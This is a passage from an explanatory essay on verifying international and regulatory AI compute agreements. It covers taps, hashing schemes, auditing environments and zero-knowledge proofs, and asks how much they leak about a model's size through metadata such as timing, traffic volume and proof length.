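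*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) shows how a cloud operator can apply a similar rule to software without relying on each program to control its own timing. The hypervisor, which manages the virtual machines, controls when data leaves them. It also gives programs an artificial clock, so they can't measure real time and include it in their results. With one release per minute, an observer who learns only whether each release contained a result gets at most 1,440 bits per day. That would slow the theft of a large file such as the weights, but hiding a model's size would still require the same delay for the whole class.

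### What padding costs for large models

Padding a model enough to hide its size entirely would take too much computation. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 430 times as much to look like one with 3 trillion. Hiding only where a model falls within a size class takes much less. The introduction's example model has about 64 billion parameters, and padding it to the next power of two, 69 billion, adds 7%. The average increase is 44%, which is still small compared with the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof. According to Song, such a proof takes at least 71 times as long per GPU as reading the prompt.

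Classes that span a factor of two may reveal too much, though. Outsiders can already use the factual knowledge of some frontier models to estimate their size to within a factor of about three in either direction, and such a class would narrow that range considerably. To reveal little beyond these estimates, a developer could put all models from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters in one class. Padding would then multiply the developer's computation by up to 10, or 3.9 on average. Two classes would reduce the average to 1.9 but leak one bit, and three would reduce it to 1.5 but leak 1.6 bits.

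These multipliers apply only if the observer can detect the computation itself, for example by measuring a server's power use. A remote verifier sees the length of a proof and the time it takes to arrive. The prover can add meaningless bytes to the proof and delay it while the hardware works on something else. In a class that spans a factor of ten, a proof that takes three minutes might have to wait half an hour, but this would require no extra computation. The prover can therefore hide a model's size from a remote verifier mainly by delaying proofs, but would need to run dummy computations to hide it from whoever runs the building.

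The classes also have to match across all kinds of metadata. Suppose the delay shows that a model has between 40 and 80 billion parameters, and the proof's length shows that it has between 55 and 110 billion. An observer who combines them can narrow the range to between 55 and 80 billion. If the prover instead assigns the model to one class and derives the delay, the proof length and the number of GPUs from that class alone, combining them reveals only the class.

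## Verification between parties who distrust each other

A bank has some protection if its regulator misuses what it learns, because both answer to the same courts, but rival states have no such protection. Suppose two rival states agree not to deploy a powerful AI model until it has passed certain safety tests. Each is then the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's, and each fears that the other will use inspections to learn about its models. A company that must open its data centre to a foreign government has the same fear.

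### The tension between transparency and security

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call the tradeoff between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. A state has to be open about its computing to show that it complies, but it believes that this openness makes it less secure. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work, which makes the tradeoff especially hard.

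*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that current verification methods would make states disclose so much that technology could spread faster between them, which could intensify the race an agreement is meant to slow. It proposes a mechanism on AI chips that acts as a trusted third party. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they built special hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked.

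Arms control offers a precedent in CIVET, a system that analyses sensor readings from nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only whether a warhead passes. Cankaya cites it in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, and proposes something similar for AI computation.

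Metadata is harder to contain in AI verification than in a warhead inspection, because the monitoring is continuous and the verifier may know which machines are involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access. A system could protect all three and still let the verifier work out a model's size from metadata.

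### Commit, challenge, recompute and disclose

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking the computations a state declares and checking that it runs no others. Their options include network taps, which intercept the data chips exchange, and small trusted clusters, which re-run part of the declared work. Cankaya arranges similar components into a sequence. He assumes the worst case, in which each side is a government colluding with all its companies, and the verifier wants to steal weights, code and training data.

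| Step | What happens | What the verifier could infer from metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | A tap hashes the traffic entering and leaving a cluster and sends the hashes to both sides. The prover keeps the data. | The volume of traffic and when the cluster is busy |
| Challenge | The verifier picks hashes at random. The prover sends the matching data to an isolated auditing environment. | The kind of work behind each hash, if the prover labels it |
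| Recompute | Computers in the environment run the model again and compare the results with the recorded outputs. | The number of active parameters, from the duration, and a ceiling on total size, from the machines |
| Disclose | The environment sends a verdict to both sides. | Anything that the timing of verdicts or a pattern of failures encodes |

The number of challenges needn't reveal anything about the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) reports that 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. This holds for a cluster of any size, so the parties can fix the number in advance.

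The volume of traffic is more informative. Cankaya and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models produce about 14,800 tokens per second on eight H800 GPUs. Together, the GPUs can perform at most about $7.9 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the models could have at most about 270 billion active parameters, or twice that with 8-bit arithmetic. Even the 16-bit limit is about seven times the true number, 37 billion. This limit would be higher still if part of the cluster were idle or training another model.

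How long the recomputation takes would be better evidence about the model, because some checks can process a finished reply all at once, as in prefill. A verifier that supplied the machines could also calibrate on identical ones. The prover can hide how long the recomputation took by releasing every verdict after a fixed delay.

The environment also needs details of how the original computation ran. Cankaya lists the type of hardware, the exact weights, the way the model was split across chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. The split alone could reveal an upper limit on the model's size, since it shows how many chips held the weights. None of these details should leave the environment. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which makes Cankaya's case for exact replay, argues that such records reduce the check to a pass or fail.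 Giving the environment these records therefore lets the prover reveal less to the verifier.

The verdict could leak information about the model because the environment contains a computer that the verifier trusts and the prover doesn't. That computer has access to the whole model, and if it is malicious, it can produce a wrong result that causes a visible failure. Cankaya counts one bit of leakage per failure, but the choice of which challenge fails can carry more. With one deliberate failure among 32 challenges, the computer can send five bits, enough to identify one of the 24 size steps from the introduction.

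Cankaya writes that even a leak of fewer than ten bits from this environment could matter, and that there is practically no tolerance for leakage to the verifier. He proposes that the parties agree on a limit on failures, after which they would investigate. They could also release one verdict for each batch of challenges, which would hide which check failed. But they would have to look more closely at any failed batch, so accidental hardware faults would cause more work.

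### The Secure Gateway Device

The tap creates a similar problem, because it has to read the prover's traffic and the verifier has to rely on its hashes. States would find it very hard to agree on a processor that both trust, since even an electron microscope may miss a backdoor that a manufacturer has hidden in a chip. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed the Secure Gateway Device, in which each side relies only on its own processors and can watch the other's.

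The device sits where traffic enters the data centre, usually after the outer layer of encryption has come off. It works as follows:

1. A component called an active warden overwrites parts of each packet that could carry hidden messages, such as port numbers. The two sides generate the replacement values together, so neither can choose them.
2. The warden holds the packets briefly and sends them on at fixed times.
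3. A processor that the verifier trusts computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
4. The hashes pass through a re-timing unit that the prover controls, which receives each hash and sends it again on its own schedule.
5. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything on the link to the verifier. The prover computes the same hashes from its own records and compares them.

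Without the re-timing unit, the verifier's processor could send correct hashes and still leak data, for example by delaying a hash slightly more to signal a 1 than to signal a 0. It could also vary the light in the fibre in ways the prover's equipment doesn't measure. The re-timing unit converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes both kinds of message. The verifier has a splitter after the unit, so it can check that the prover hasn't altered any hashes.

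The tap doesn't send timestamps either, because their last digits could carry a message. Both sides note when the hashes arrive instead.

These measures stop the verifier's processor from adding anything to the hashes, but they don't hide how many hashes there are. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that sends 200 million tokens per second, each in its own frame (a unit of data on the network). If the re-timing unit releases hashes every 10 milliseconds and each hash covers 150 frames, it releases about 13,300 hashes at a time. If demand halves at night, so does that number. This leak remains even though the prover can see it on its copy of the link.

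A prover could keep the number of frames constant by adding dummy frames when demand is low. The auditing environment would have to recognise the dummies, and the prover would have to store or regenerate them in case of a challenge.

The device is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months, and they say security specialists need to test and attack the setup.

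### How much traffic one hash covers

The parties also have to decide how much traffic goes into each hash. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 frames of one token each, and two replies are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins with the remaining 40. The prover has to submit both prompts and both replies to answer a challenge to the first hash. The verifier can't see where one reply ends, but it can multiply the number of hashes by 150 to get the total number of tokens.

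Covering more frames with each hash only makes this count less precise. With a billion frames per hash, the 100,000-GPU cluster would send one hash every five seconds at full load and one every ten at half load. The count stops revealing the volume only if each hash covers a fixed period instead of a fixed number of frames. The table compares the options for this cluster, with all figures calculated from its token rate. Each hash is 32 bytes long.

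| One hash covers | Hashes per day | Size of a year's hashes | What the count reveals | Tokens to recompute per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 17 trillion | 200 petabytes | Exact number of frames | 1 |
| 150 frames | 115 billion | 1.3 petabytes | Number of frames to within 150 | 150 |
| 1 second | 86,400 | 1 gigabyte | Nothing about volume | 200 million |
| 1 month | One per month | 384 bytes | Nothing about volume | 500 trillion |

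Challenges are impractical when each one covers a long period. An auditing environment with 100 GPUs as fast as the cluster's would need about 17 minutes to recompute one second of the cluster's output, so 3,200 challenges would take 37 days. With 150 frames per hash, the same number of challenges covers only 480,000 tokens. Those GPUs could produce that many tokens in under three seconds, though they would also have to process the prompts and the rest of each reply.

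A Merkle tree could avoid this tradeoff. The tap would hash small groups of frames, combine the hashes into a tree and publish only the tree's root once per second. The auditing environment could then pick one small group at random and check it against the root. The verifier would see one hash per second regardless of the amount of traffic, as long as the number of groups was not revealed outside the auditing environment.

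Hashes that cover very few tokens also expose the text. If a hash covers a single token in a predictable template, the verifier can hash the template with each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could test $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ hashes in a month, enough to recover sequences of almost seven tokens if about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or including about 100 frames in each hash. An unpredictable timestamp in the message would also act as a salt.

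### Three ways to recompute

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar cycle, but its tap records commitments to encrypted traffic, so it can leak only the amount of traffic and not the content. The prover then has to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The paper offers three ways to do this without revealing confidential data, which differ in what they expose to the verifier.

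| Arrangement | Who handles the model | What the verifier could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The prover recomputes inside an enclosure that the verifier controls | The prover's machines | Number of machines, duration, data volume, power and heat |
| The verifier recomputes inside an enclosure that the prover controls | The verifier's machines | Any message that gets past the prover's controls |
| The prover makes a zero-knowledge proof | The prover's machines | The circuit in ordinary schemes, and the length and timing of the proof |

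When the prover recomputes in the verifier's enclosure, the weights stay on hardware that the prover trusts. The verifier controls the walls, so it can be sure that nobody outside is feeding answers to the machines. But the verifier can also measure power and heat, as it could with an enclave in its own facility, so the prover would have to run dummy work to hide the model's size. If the enclosure is in another building, the prover also has to send the encrypted weights there, which reveals the file's length.

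When the verifier recomputes in the prover's enclosure, the prover can hide the computation's duration, power use and heat. But the verifier's machine then contains the model's exact details, and it could leak them if it had a way to send data out. An outside observer has to estimate the number of layers from noisy signals, while the machine could send the exact number in seven or eight bits. The prover would also have to keep the machine or destroy its memory afterwards.

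Cankaya's auditing environment is closest to this second arrangement. It contains at least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the environment until their outputs agree. Cankaya would prefer to have one in each of the prover's data centres, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even encrypted. A shared environment would mean fewer places to guard, but the prover would have to send data to it.

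A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the verifier's hardware to handle the model. But ordinary schemes make the architecture public, and Cankaya says even Guo and colleagues' architecture-hiding scheme leaks the model's approximate scale. A bank may accept this, but a rival state may consider scale one of the secrets it most wants to protect.

These proofs are slow, but that is easier to tolerate if the verifier checks only a random sample of requests. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's pass over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one GPU can make about 108 proofs per day, and 100 GPUs can make about 11,000. If none of those 11,000 proofs fails, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

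A verifier who knows how many GPUs make the proofs could also estimate the model's size from the daily number of proofs. Cankaya assumes that proving time grows with the square root of the parameter count, so a model 100 times as large would produce a tenth as many proofs, or about 11 per GPU per day. That assumption is based on models with up to 13 billion parameters and probably fails for much larger ones, because the prover has to process every weight. The prover can avoid the leak by agreeing to a fixed daily number of proofs that it could meet with any permitted model.

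### Coarse totals or individual computations

All these proposals involve recording a lot of evidence. The parties could instead monitor only aggregate figures, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the share of computing that goes to training. These figures contain no weights, prompts or replies, so the verifier has little to steal.

Cankaya argues that computation totals also verify little. His example rules would require developers to keep a model's reasoning readable, report new models, deploy only approved ones and prevent uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. A total doesn't show which model ran or what it did. An approved model could use the same amount of computation to run a banned influence campaign as to translate novels. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, although he asks his readers whether this is too ambitious.

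The opposing view is that coarse monitoring is cheaper, can start sooner and only has to raise a warning that leads to a closer inspection. Coarse monitoring also limits the damage if the monitoring system is compromised, because an attacker could learn how busy a data centre is from a power meter but could obtain the model itself from an auditing environment.

A verification system can use detailed evidence without disclosing the details. In Cankaya's design, the verifier receives hashes and a verdict, which can reveal almost nothing about the model's size if schedules are fixed. A coarse report of total computation, by contrast, gives the verifier a number that depends directly on that size. A detailed system could therefore leak less about scale than a coarse one, provided that the detailed system's isolation works.

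As a middle course, the prover can publish labels for its hashes. In one of Cankaya's examples, the prover labels a range of hashes as a file download. Such labels help the verifier choose useful challenges, but they can reveal a file's size. Suppose the prover loads the introduction's 129-gigabyte example model in frames of 1,500 bytes, with 150 frames per hash. The file then accounts for about 573,000 hashes, and the verifier can calculate its size to within 225 kilobytes. The prover can avoid revealing the model's size by giving all file transfers and system traffic the same label, or by padding model files to a standard size.

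### When the rule is about scale

Some rules require the prover to disclose the scale of training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) cites US Executive Order 14110, which for a time required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Baker and colleagues also mention a rule limiting the number of operations used to train a model.

An exact total of training operations would let the verifier estimate the model's size. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as a forward pass. If the total is $10^{26}$ operations, a dense model has about 910 billion parameters if it was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and about 410 billion if it was trained on 100. A verifier who knows only that the ratio lies between 20 and 100 can therefore estimate the model's size to within a range of little more than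 a factor of two.

If the rule only sets a limit, the auditing environment can report whether the total is below it, which reveals at most one bit. The environment still has to establish the total without showing it to the verifier. Power readings alone aren't enough, because they only give an upper limit on how much computation a prover could have hidden. A prover may also try to bypass the monitoring, so the verifier needs some assurance that the records are complete.

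A rule with several thresholds reveals more about a model's size than a rule with one, so states that want to keep their models' sizes secret have to settle the number and spacing of the thresholds when they negotiate the agreement.
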